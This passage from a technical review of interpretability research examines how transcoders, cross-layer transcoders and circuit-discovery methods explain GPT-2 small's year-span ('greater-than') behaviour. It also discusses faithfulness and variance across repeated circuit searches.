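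Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a substitute that should be easier to interpret. Goodfire, an interpretability company, later applied a variant of the method to the same task. The two studies describe the comparison rather differently, and neither establishes how GPT-2 itself computes it.

### How a transcoder works

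A transcoder receives the same input $x$ as an MLP and learns to produce the same output. It has many more units than the MLP has neurons, and only a few of them, called features, are active at a time:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of $z(x)$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's row of $W_{enc}$, its encoder vector, determines which inputs activate it, and its column of $W_{dec}$, its decoder vector, is what it adds to the residual stream. Training minimises

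$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

The first term penalises differences from the real MLP's output, and the second penalises feature activations. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a less accurate approximation.

An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks down a set of activations into features without modelling how the MLP produced them. To connect such a feature to one in a later layer, a researcher has to go through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Transcoder features connect directly. Let $d_i$ be the decoder vector of feature $i$ in an early layer and $e_j$ the encoder vector of feature $j$ in a later one. Treating the scaling in layer normalisation as fixed, feature $i$ adds

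$$z_i(x)\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

to the input of feature $j$ at the same token position. The first factor depends on the prompt. The second is input-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the weights. If it is 0.5 and feature $i$ has an activation of 4, feature $j$ receives 2, and on a prompt where feature $i$ is inactive it receives nothing.

If an attention head carries the information from another position, the contribution is

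$$A\,z_i(x)\,(e_j \cdot W_O W_V d_i)$$

where $A$ is the head's attention weight. This weight also depends on the prompt, and the method takes it as given. Transcoders therefore can't explain how the heads find YY, which the 2023 study had also left largely open.

The input-invariant factor can also be used to test a feature without a prompt. Replacing $d_i$ with a token's embedding gives a de-embedding score, which estimates how strongly that token would activate the feature. The same calculations work for neurons, which also have fixed input and output vectors. The argument for using transcoders instead is that they need far fewer units for a given behaviour.

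### MLP 10 as a set of year ranges

Dunefsky and colleagues first traced the most important paths backwards on a single prompt. These paths led to MLP 10 features, which received information from earlier features through a9.h1. The researchers then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked out the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most. If "all 100" is literal, the prompts include 1700 and 1799, which Hanna and colleagues had excluded.

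For almost all of these features, the five tokens with the highest de-embedding scores included two-digit numbers. This is striking because GPT-2 has only 100 such tokens in a vocabulary of more than 50,000, and the scores come from the weights along the path through a9.h1 rather than from year-span prompts.

Dunefsky and colleagues plotted which start years activate each of the three features with the highest variance, and which end years each feature raises. Each feature responds most to a range of start years, raises the end years after that range and lowers those before it. This suggests that MLP 10 divides the century into ranges and raises the years after the range that contains the start year.

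The path through a9.h1 carries only part of the input to MLP 10. In the 2023 search, MLPs 8 and 9 had the largest effects through MLP 10. A feature may respond differently to the token "32" when its input comes from one head alone than when it also includes the outputs of those two MLPs.

### How few features are enough

To compare features with neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked both by variance, kept the top $k$ for every $k$ from 1 to 65, and set the rest to zero. They then measured the probability difference. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons. Even the full transcoder didn't recover all of the original performance.

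Performance fell sharply when Dunefsky and colleagues added the 24th feature, tc10[5315], which raises all the years' logits about equally. They suggest that this equal effect explains the drop, and also show results without the feature. But adding the same amount to every year's logit doesn't change the years' probabilities relative to one another, so it can't by itself make the model favour earlier years. The feature may instead lower performance through MLP 11, or through the last layer normalisation, where a large addition shrinks the effect of everything else.

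The comparison may also be biased against the neurons. Neurons with high variance don't necessarily have a large effect on the predicted years, and Hanna and colleagues had ranked neurons by their effect. Setting thousands of neurons to zero also removes the constant part of their contribution, which is the same on every prompt. A transcoder can store much of that part in $b_{dec}$, which stays in place when its features are set to zero.

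A few coarse features could also produce a high probability difference without a precise comparison. A model could have nine features, one for each decade of start years from the 00s to the 80s, each of which moves all the probability onto the years after its decade. After 1732, this model would choose only among 40 to 99. Its probability difference would be 100% for every start year up to 89 and, even if it were zero for the 90s, would average about 91%, compared with GPT-2's 81.7%. Yet the model would never answer 33 after 1732, and its cutoff sharpness would be zero for most start years, whereas GPT-2 makes a sharp step at the start year.

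### Features that write to several layers

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the cross-layer transcoder at the AI company Anthropic. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If $a^{k}$ holds the activations of the features in layer $k$, the imitation of the MLP in layer $l$ is

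$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{dec}^{k \to l}\, a^{k}$$

The aim is to represent something that several layers build up together as one feature instead of a chain of near-copies.

Ameisen and colleagues use the transcoder in two ways. One is a full replacement model, which runs with the imitations in place of all the MLPs. Their largest one for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and gave the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts came from the Pile, a large collection of text, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

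The local replacement model, which is used to study a single prompt, copies the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors and adds an error term wherever a transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. It therefore matches the original exactly on that prompt, however poor the transcoders are, so the match doesn't show that it will respond correctly when the input changes. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and its transcoder outputs 7. The error term is 3, and the total is 10. If a change to the input then lowers the MLP's output to 4 but the transcoder's only to 6, the local model gives 9 instead of 4, because the error term stays at 3.

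Goodfire applied the method to year spans in GPT-2 small. The undated write-up appeared between March 2025, when Anthropic published the method, and March 2026. Goodfire trained its transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text, with 49,152 features in each of the twelve layers, or 589,824 in total. On average, 79 features were active. The "token accuracy" was 59%, presumably the share of tokens on which the full replacement model made the same top prediction as GPT-2.

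Goodfire used the local version for the year-span analysis. It does not report the probability difference for the transcoder without error terms, so it is unclear how well the 589,824 features do the task alone.

### The features behind one prompt

Goodfire built its graph from a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, it took the 16 features with the largest direct contributions, up to 160 in total. It then ran about 100 prompts with different start years and made a heatmap for each feature, showing how much the feature raises or lowers every end year. Goodfire selected nine of these by hand for being clear or interesting.

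| Feature | Start years that activate it | Effect on end years |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Raises those above 12, especially above 60 |
| 407684 | Nearly all | Raises those above about 15, strongly lowers the rest |
| 451291 | Many, with gaps | Mainly raises those above 39 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Raises 10 to about 30, lowers later ones |
| 349410 | Only 11 | Raises those around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Raises the same low range, lowers larger ones |
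| 399423 | Odd years | Raises even years, lowers odd ones |
| 456115 | Not given | Raises multiples of five, lowers their neighbours |
| 475549 | Mostly years ending in 1 | Raises years ending in 2 |

The first two features have a cutoff close to 11 because Goodfire chose them for that start year. Feature 425104 raises 62 even when the start year is 1790. The arithmetic largely explains why such influential features depend so little on the input, which puzzled Goodfire. Each heatmap has rank one, just like a single neuron's, so its cutoff can't move with the start year. ReLU rules out negative activations, so the start year can't reverse the feature's effect either. These two constraints also produce the column pattern that Goodfire sees in both its heatmaps and those of the 2023 neurons, so the shared pattern is not evidence that the two mechanisms match.

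Feature 402486 favours small numbers, which Goodfire describes as apparently wrong for the task. But when the starting year is 1711, the years from 12 to 26 are correct answers, and GPT-2 tends to predict fairly short spans. A feature that makes distant years less likely could contribute to that tendency without helping with the comparison.

The multiples-of-five feature, 456115, may also be part of why GPT-2 prefers round end years after a round start year, as it did in the worst-case tests. Feature 475549 would raise 12 after 1711, which is the next year. A graph of everything that affects the next token will include such features, even though they may distract from an explanation of greater-than alone.

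The parity feature is harder to interpret. In ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". Goodfire concludes that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one example. A heatmap and a set of texts are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Ablating the feature in both kinds of sentence would test it more directly.

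### When the heatmap and the texts disagree

Goodfire also looked at the texts that activate each feature most, and for many features these suggest a different pattern from the heatmap. In its top texts, feature 425104 is active before the largest year in a series, including one in Roman numerals, so it seems to depend on the earlier numbers, but its heatmap shows almost no such dependence. The heatmap for feature 349410 is blank except for start year 11, but its top texts include timestamps, dates and technical specifications with various numbers below 30.

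Goodfire suggests that the heatmaps miss interactions between features, or that a method designed for ordinary transformer components may not suit features with several outputs. The heatmap also varies only one number in one sentence, while the top texts cover many contexts but only the feature's strongest activations. A feature could therefore be active before small numbers in general and still respond to only one start year in this sentence.

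The texts are also weak evidence that a feature compares numbers. A feature that is active before large numbers may just predict that a large number comes next, without comparing it with anything. Ameisen and colleagues similarly misread an addition feature when they looked only at the texts. They thought it represented sums ending in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. They could correct the mistake because with addition they could check every pair of inputs.

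### Neurons, features and cross-layer features

| | Neurons | Transcoder features | Cross-layer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of GPT-2 | MLP 10 | MLP 10 | All MLPs |
| Chosen by | Effect on the probability difference | Variance over 100 start years | Effect on the logits after 1711 |
| Typical pattern | Irregular, often over ranges of years | A range of start years and the years after it | Nearly all start years, or very few |
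| Combined effect | Top 100 or 200 resemble the whole MLP | A handful recover most of the performance | Not tested |

The transcoder features of MLP 10 are the tidiest of the three. Like the neurons that treat neighbouring years alike, they are weak evidence that the model compares years rather than using a lookup table. As Goodfire points out, feature 349410 looks more like an entry in such a table because it is specific to a single start year. But a search based on 1711 will naturally find features specific to 11. Repeating the search for 1712 and 1750 would show whether other years have their own features.

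The studies also locate the computation in different layers. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found that MLP 10 had the largest direct effect of those they measured, and that MLP 8 acted mainly through later MLPs. Goodfire's top feature for the answer 18 is in layer 8. If Goodfire numbers its features consecutively by layer, as this feature's position implies, all nine features in the table are in layers 7 to 9.

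The two results may be compatible. To draw a heatmap, Goodfire sums everything a feature writes to its own layer and all later ones. The heatmap can therefore attribute part of the output of MLPs 9, 10 and 11 to a feature that reads the residual stream at layer 8. The 2023 analysis would attribute the same effect to those later MLPs. The cross-layer picture is simpler partly because it omits the intermediate steps.

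### Does the substitute compute the same way?

Leaving out steps is a problem if each later MLP transforms the result rather than repeating what the earlier one did. The 2023 experiments suggested that the late MLPs compute the comparison in stages. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows how a cross-layer transcoder can hide such stages. When applied to a small model built to compute a known logical function in several steps, the transcoder gave the right outputs but learned one-step routes to them from the input.

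The training penalty helps explain this. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, it depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers has a combined length $\sqrt{4} = 2$ times that of a feature that writes to one. Four separate features, one for each layer, would incur the penalty four times. Training therefore favours early features that write to many layers, whether or not the model works that way.

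The effect appears in GPT-2 small too. In one experiment, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders that each imitated a single MLP had similar numbers in every layer. This is a reason to trust Hanna and colleagues' patching results over the feature graph when they disagree about the order of the computation, though it doesn't prove that Goodfire's year-span features skip a step.

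An ordinary transcoder can also be misleading. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When one input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature just for that input, although the original layer had no such special case. This happened because memorising the input let the transcoder use one active feature instead of three.

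Such a feature might add up the first three inputs, subtract 2, and write the result to all three places. For the memorised input (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.5, the real layer gives (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The layer and the feature therefore have different Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah found that training with a penalty for mismatched Jacobians removed the memorised feature almost entirely.

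Feature 349410 could be an artefact of this kind, a shortcut that the transcoder learned and GPT-2 doesn't have. It could equally reflect a real special case in GPT-2. Neither the heatmap nor the top texts can distinguish the two, but changing GPT-2's activations along the feature's direction could. If the feature is real, this change should have a much stronger effect after 1711 than after 1712.

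Ameisen and colleagues ran general tests of this sort on their own models by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then comparing the effects. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they had the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph of features is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains. No such figures exist for the year-span graph.

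### Features that are really neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, comparing their features with the neurons of the MLPs that the transcoders imitate. Many features had almost the same input and output directions as a single neuron. In late layers, these "neuron features" accounted for about half of all feature activity.

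The neuron features also matched the real MLP best. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone reached the same similarity, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Most features changed when Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the training from a different random start. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second run, and nearly half of those were neuron features.

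Their results also weaken the case that transcoders need fewer units. When they kept only the most active neurons and set the rest to zero, the result imitated the MLP poorly. After they trained a single linear map to correct the output, the corrected neurons came closer to the original model's predictions than the transcoders did, although they still reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. Dunefsky and colleagues had compared trained features with neurons that had no such correction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* likewise found that circuits made of neurons can be as small and faithful as those made of learned features.

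Transcoders may still make some neurons easier to understand. For the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activated three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, while the transcoder combined neurons into features specific to red. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested transcoders on a model whose true features are known by design, and they recovered those features better than sparse autoencoders did in every configuration. This shows that transcoders can find the right features when a layer consists of them, which may not be true of GPT-2's MLPs.

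Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test GPT-2, and they looked only briefly at cross-layer transcoders. In two of these, the features that wrote most to other layers tended to resemble neurons least. Comparing the year-span features of MLP 10 with its neurons would be simple, since it needs only the weights. If each of the three features matches one neuron, the transcoder has mostly selected parts that Hanna and colleagues could already see. If the features combine many neurons, the next step would be to check whether a second transcoder, trained from a different random initialization, finds the same year spans.

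## Many circuits for one behaviour (2025 to 2026)

Just as transcoder features can change when training uses a different random seed, two searches for the year-span circuit may return different edges. If both circuits score high on faithfulness, the scores can't show which one describes how GPT-2 works, or whether both describe the same mechanism. Since 2025, several studies have measured how much circuits vary and tested whether different circuits mean different mechanisms.

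### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each subgraph with everything outside it deleted and found 85 perfect circuits, meaning subgraphs that always gave the right answer.

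They then looked for the logic that each circuit uses. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. For inputs A and B, a network could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second is false. It could also compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true. The neurons' activations usually fitted more than one interpretation, with an average of 536 per circuit.

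Searching the network for an algorithm chosen in advance did not give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms, looked for neurons that might hold their intermediate values, and swapped activations between inputs to check that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways to match intermediate values to neurons that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

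As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't narrow the interpretations to one.

These counts don't carry over directly to GPT-2. A circuit for XOR has to handle only four combinations of inputs, with some added noise, while a year-span circuit has to match probabilities for many start years. The circuit test also checks only that the subgraph can perform the task by itself. A completeness test would rule out many of the 85 circuits if the full network relies on parts that they leave out.

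### Greater-than circuits from 330 searches

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched GPT-2 small for the greater-than circuit many times. They varied the prompt sample, the replacement values, the methods for scoring edges and combining scores across prompts, and the pruning. Together, the 330 resulting circuits contained only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. About half of these edges appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%.

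The table shows some of the 50 most frequent edges and whether they belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found by hand.

| Edge | Share of the 330 circuits | In the 2023 circuit |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 10 to the logits | 91.5% | Yes |
| MLP 9 to MLP 10 | 89.1% | Yes |
| a9.h9 to the logits | 83.9% | No |
| MLP 3 to MLP 4 | 83.0% | No |
| a8.h3 to the query of a9.h9 | 79.7% | No |
| MLP 8 to the logits | 64.8% | Yes |
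| MLP 11 to the logits | 62.4% | Yes |
| a9.h1 to the logits | 51.8% | Yes |

Only the top four edges are in more than 80% of the circuits, although the text of the paper gives the number as seven.

The most frequent edges match the 2023 account well for the late MLPs but much less well for the heads. The top two edges both involve MLP 10, which had the largest direct effect of the MLPs that Hanna and colleagues compared. Of the seven heads that carry the start year in the 2023 account, only a9.h1 and a8.h8 appear in the top 50, while a9.h9, which is not one of the seven, is near the top. Surprisingly, the edge from MLP 9 to the logits isn't in the top 50, although patching that path reduced performance by 28% in 2023.

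Some of this disagreement probably comes from mixing different ablations. When activations are replaced with an average over prompts, the circuit has to supply information that the 01-input would leave in place, such as the century, so heads that handle it become important. The percentages also depend on which settings Méloux and colleagues included and how often, so they are not the probability that an edge belongs to the mechanism.

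Another experiment measured how much the effect of a single edge varies between prompts. For exact patching on greater-than, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. For EAP, the fast gradient estimate, it often exceeded the mean. Some variation is inevitable with year spans. Changing 02 to 01 affects the task much less than changing 60 to 01, so the same mechanism would produce different edge effects on the two prompts.

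Averaging should remove most of this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 1.6% of the mean. An error that small can't remove an important edge from the circuit, but it can change which edges near the cutoff are included. Counting shared edges gives these edges as much weight as MLP 10's connection to the logits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a measure weighted by importance might reveal a stable core.

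Their most extreme greater-than result comes from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges, which disagreed with the model's answer on 19% and 20% of prompts. The circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Because they differ in size, their overlap could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36. Llama 3 models split years into tokens differently from GPT-2, and Llama-3-8B fails the original prompt completely, so these circuits may have little to do with comparing years.

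Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the circuits found on resampled prompts have an average overlap above 0.8. They point out that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are valid. Noise from a limited sample or a rough estimate would go away with more data or a better method, but real non-uniqueness would remain even with unlimited data.

### New samples, new wording and single prompts

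*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation. Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes when the search uses new prompts of the same kind. Rephrasing variance is how much the circuit changes when the prompts are worded differently. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's score changes from prompt to prompt.

They trace part of the resampling variance to EAP-IG, which multiplies an edge's total change in activation by the average slope of the task score. This can mislead when the activation changes most where the slope is zero. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change that happens at the same point. If $a^k$ is the activation after $k$ of $K$ steps from the corrupted input to the clean one, and $g^k$ is the slope there, the two scores are

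$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K-a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

Wu and colleagues prove that when a score is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as patching them would. They also give a counterexample showing that EAP-IG doesn't always do so.

| Part of the path | Change in activation | Slope | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
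| First third | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Middle third | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last third | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

Patching this edge changes the score by 2/3, and CEAP gives the same value. EAP-IG multiplies the edge's total change, 5/3, by the average slope, 2/3, and gets 10/9. Another edge changes by 3 with a constant slope of 1/3, so its true effect is 1, and both methods give that value. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, even though the first has the smaller true effect.

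For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts and extracted a circuit from each. They plotted the circuits' overlap and unfaithfulness (the distance of the normalised score from 1) against the number of edges. The tests included greater-than in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two larger models. Across the experiments, CEAP's circuits generally overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's, but they weren't consistently more faithful. At least some of the variation between earlier circuits was therefore noise from the scoring method rather than a property of the model.

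Sample-wise variance is mostly harmless. The normalised score divides by the difference between the model's performance on clean and corrupted inputs, and this difference can be tiny. In the following invented numbers, each circuit's performance is 0.04 below the model's.

| Start year | Model, clean input | Model, 01-input | Circuit | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 2.00 |
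| 60 | 0.80 | −0.90 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The same error looks about 85 times worse for the early start year. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores generally came from prompts on which the model's own difference was close to zero. They therefore prefer to sum the differences over all prompts before dividing. This gives such prompts little weight, but errors in opposite directions can cancel.

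Scores on one prompt can also get worse as the circuit grows. On a sentence testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, unfaithfulness rose from 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges to about 80 for a larger one. A small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence.

Rephrasing variance is more serious. On verb agreement, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups by sentence form, with almost no overlap. In one case, the difference also affected the output. After "The teachers the parent", the full model favoured the right verb form by 0.12, and the circuit found for that prompt favoured it by 0.07. On the same prompt, a circuit found for "The senators like to watch television shows and" favoured the wrong form by 0.22.

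The greater-than results don't test rephrasing, because every prompt has the same wording. Wu and colleagues appear to group these prompts by the tens digit of the start year. The circuits for the 10s to the 90s form what they call a "smooth continuum" instead of separate clusters. That description doesn't cover the years 02 to 09, and Hanna and colleagues had found that the embeddings of those tokens form a separate cluster.

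The 01-input removes more as the start year gets later, which alone would shift the ranking of the edges, so a gradual change doesn't require a different mechanism for each decade. But because of this change, a circuit averaged over all start years may not describe any individual start year especially well.

### Different copying circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests directly whether different-looking circuits do different things. It uses a copying task, not greater-than. The model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C again, and has to predict D. The rule is the same whatever the tokens are, so the researchers could switch between common and rare words without changing the task.

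They divided the words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a control set drawn from all four. For each of five Pythia models, they then ran ACDC, a search that removes edges one at a time, on three samples from each of the five sets, producing 75 circuits.

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. This is weak evidence that the models process rare and common words differently, because even repeated searches within one band found quite different circuits. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.39.

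The differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. On a new sample from its own band, a circuit kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy on average. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In models above 70 million parameters, swapping activations between bands usually made the model give the answer that went with the swapped activations, almost exactly as often as swapping within a band did.

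The researchers also looked for a core of edges shared across the circuits. In models with more than 70 million parameters, edges selected for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Edges selected for all five recovered 67% in the model with 160 million parameters and only 14% in the largest.

Interchangeable edges could explain this contrast. A mechanism with ten essential edges and ten places where either of two edges will do would have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal circuits, each with 20 edges. If each search picks one edge from each pair at random, two circuits typically share the ten essential edges and five of the others. That is 15 of the 25 edges found in either circuit, an overlap of 0.6. Over five searches, exactly one edge of each pair appears in most of the circuits, so the majority core is always a complete circuit. The edges present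 in all five usually miss most of the pairs, so they don't form a complete circuit.

The core is good evidence that the edges can substitute for one another, but the same arithmetic means it can't show whether the substitutes are a few edges or whole mechanisms. Suppose a model had two completely separate mechanisms and each search found one of them at random. A majority vote over five searches would return whichever mechanism came up more often, and that mechanism would work perfectly.

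A control experiment tested whether the method would miss separate mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, at least in a small model built to have one.

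*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also repeated its main tests on verb agreement, where circuits again worked well across frequency bands. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, because they changed the form of the sentence, while this paper changed only the nouns. A model may well use the same route for rare and common nouns but a different one for a different sentence structure.

### Source-level and edge-level scoring

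A circuit's score also depends on what the test leaves intact. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges in the circuit, while source-level scoring keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit.

In the four-node toy graph from the background section, the circuit was the chain from input to A to B to output. The input, A and B each send out an edge of the chain, so source-level scoring restores all six edges of the graph. Restoring every edge gives the full model's output of 48, so the perfect source-level score is no evidence that the chain is a good circuit. Edge-level scoring gives an output of 30, or 50% on the normalised score.

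The effect can be much larger in GPT-2 small, where MLP 0 has 408 outgoing edges. A circuit that includes only one of them would get the other 407 as well.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures the gap between source-level and edge-level scoring for the strict core, the edges found in all five sets. The core's accuracy was 51% to 99% with source-level scoring and 12% to 62% with edge-level scoring. The gap grew from 22 points in the smallest model to 85 points in the largest. It is wide partly because the strict core is a poor circuit. The complete ACDC circuits in the models above 70 million parameters reached 88% to 96% with edge-level scoring, so source-level scoring could add at most 12 points.

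The main year-span tests used paths or edges, so they don't have this problem. O'Neill and Bui's score of 76.5% does, because they ablated whole heads and left every MLP in place. Source-level scores aren't always higher, though. The "Mary" and "John" circuit scored better when researchers ablated edges rather than whole heads.

### When a circuit fails on another version of the prompt

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* looks at the opposite risk, that one circuit may hide several mechanisms. The researchers mixed equal numbers of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box, then searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a single circuit.

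| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| A mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit fails on the other's task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. It is mostly a combination of the two, which its faithfulness scores do not show.

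The researchers then tested different versions of each task, such as active and passive sentences or two people instead of three. The four tasks were "Mary" and "John", boxes, addition and repeated sequences, and did not include greater-than. They extracted a circuit from each version, ran it on the other, and counted a failure if it did worse than that version's own circuit by more than sampling noise.

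| | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3 pairs | 6 pairs | 1 pair |
| All three models | 43 pairs | 86 pairs | 7 pairs |

One-way success is the most common result. It could mean that one version needs everything the other needs and more, or that the two mechanisms partly overlap. Edge overlap is little help in deciding which, since its median was 0.55 for pairs that worked in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

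For greater-than, the closest evidence is that Hanna and colleagues' circuits for years, prices and rising sequences work on one another's tasks. However, their 2023 circuit needed three extra components for sequences. The tasks seem to share a mechanism, with an extra part for sequences, which would fit the one-way pattern.

### One mechanism or no single circuit?

These results have two possible explanations. GPT-2 may use a single mechanism with some interchangeable connections, so different searches find different edges of it. Or the behaviour may have no single circuit when the graph's nodes are whole heads and MLPs, either because GPT-2 has several complete routes or because the important edges change with the prompt.

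In their study of toy networks, Méloux and colleagues ask whether uniqueness matters. Two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so either may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict a system. Faithful circuits, however, can disagree when the prompt changes. Each of the two verb-agreement circuits followed the model on its own prompt, but one of them favoured the wrong verb on the other's prompt.

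The readings lead to different expectations for year spans.

| Test | One mechanism with interchangeable edges | No single circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between many repeated searches | Spread around one typical value | Separate groups if there are distinct routes |
| A circuit found on start years 10 to 19, run on 80 to 89 | About as faithful as on its own years | Much less faithful if the edges depend on the start year |
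| Removing one circuit's information about the start year | The preference for later years mostly disappears | Another route largely preserves it |

The 2023 circuit's high score isn't enough to choose between them, because the addition and box experiment shows that averaging over different prompts can produce a faithful combination of circuits. The smooth change across start years is evidence against a few sharply separate routes, but it doesn't show whether the edges themselves change or only their importance. Testing circuits from early start years on late ones, and scoring individual edges, would show which of these changes.

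Removing a whole circuit is the best test for backup routes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing a single copying circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six, so the remaining edges could not do the task alone. The paper does not settle whether the models have several independent routes, which would require ablating several circuits. For year spans, the nearest equivalent is Hanna and colleagues' reversed test from 2023, but the 01-input made the circuit favour early years, which could have hidden a weaker route. Replacing the circuit's outputs with averages over start years would remove that bias. If the model still preferred later years, a second search could look for the remaining route, and ablating both circuits together would show whether each compensates for the loss of the other.

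The answer may differ between the two halves of the circuit. The edges from MLP 9 to MLP 10 and from MLP 10 to the logits recur under most search settings, which suggests a shared final stage. The heads that bring the start year to that stage vary much more, and five of the seven heads from 2023 are missing from the most frequent edges. Ablating the heads and the late MLPs separately would therefore be more informative than ablating the whole circuit at once.
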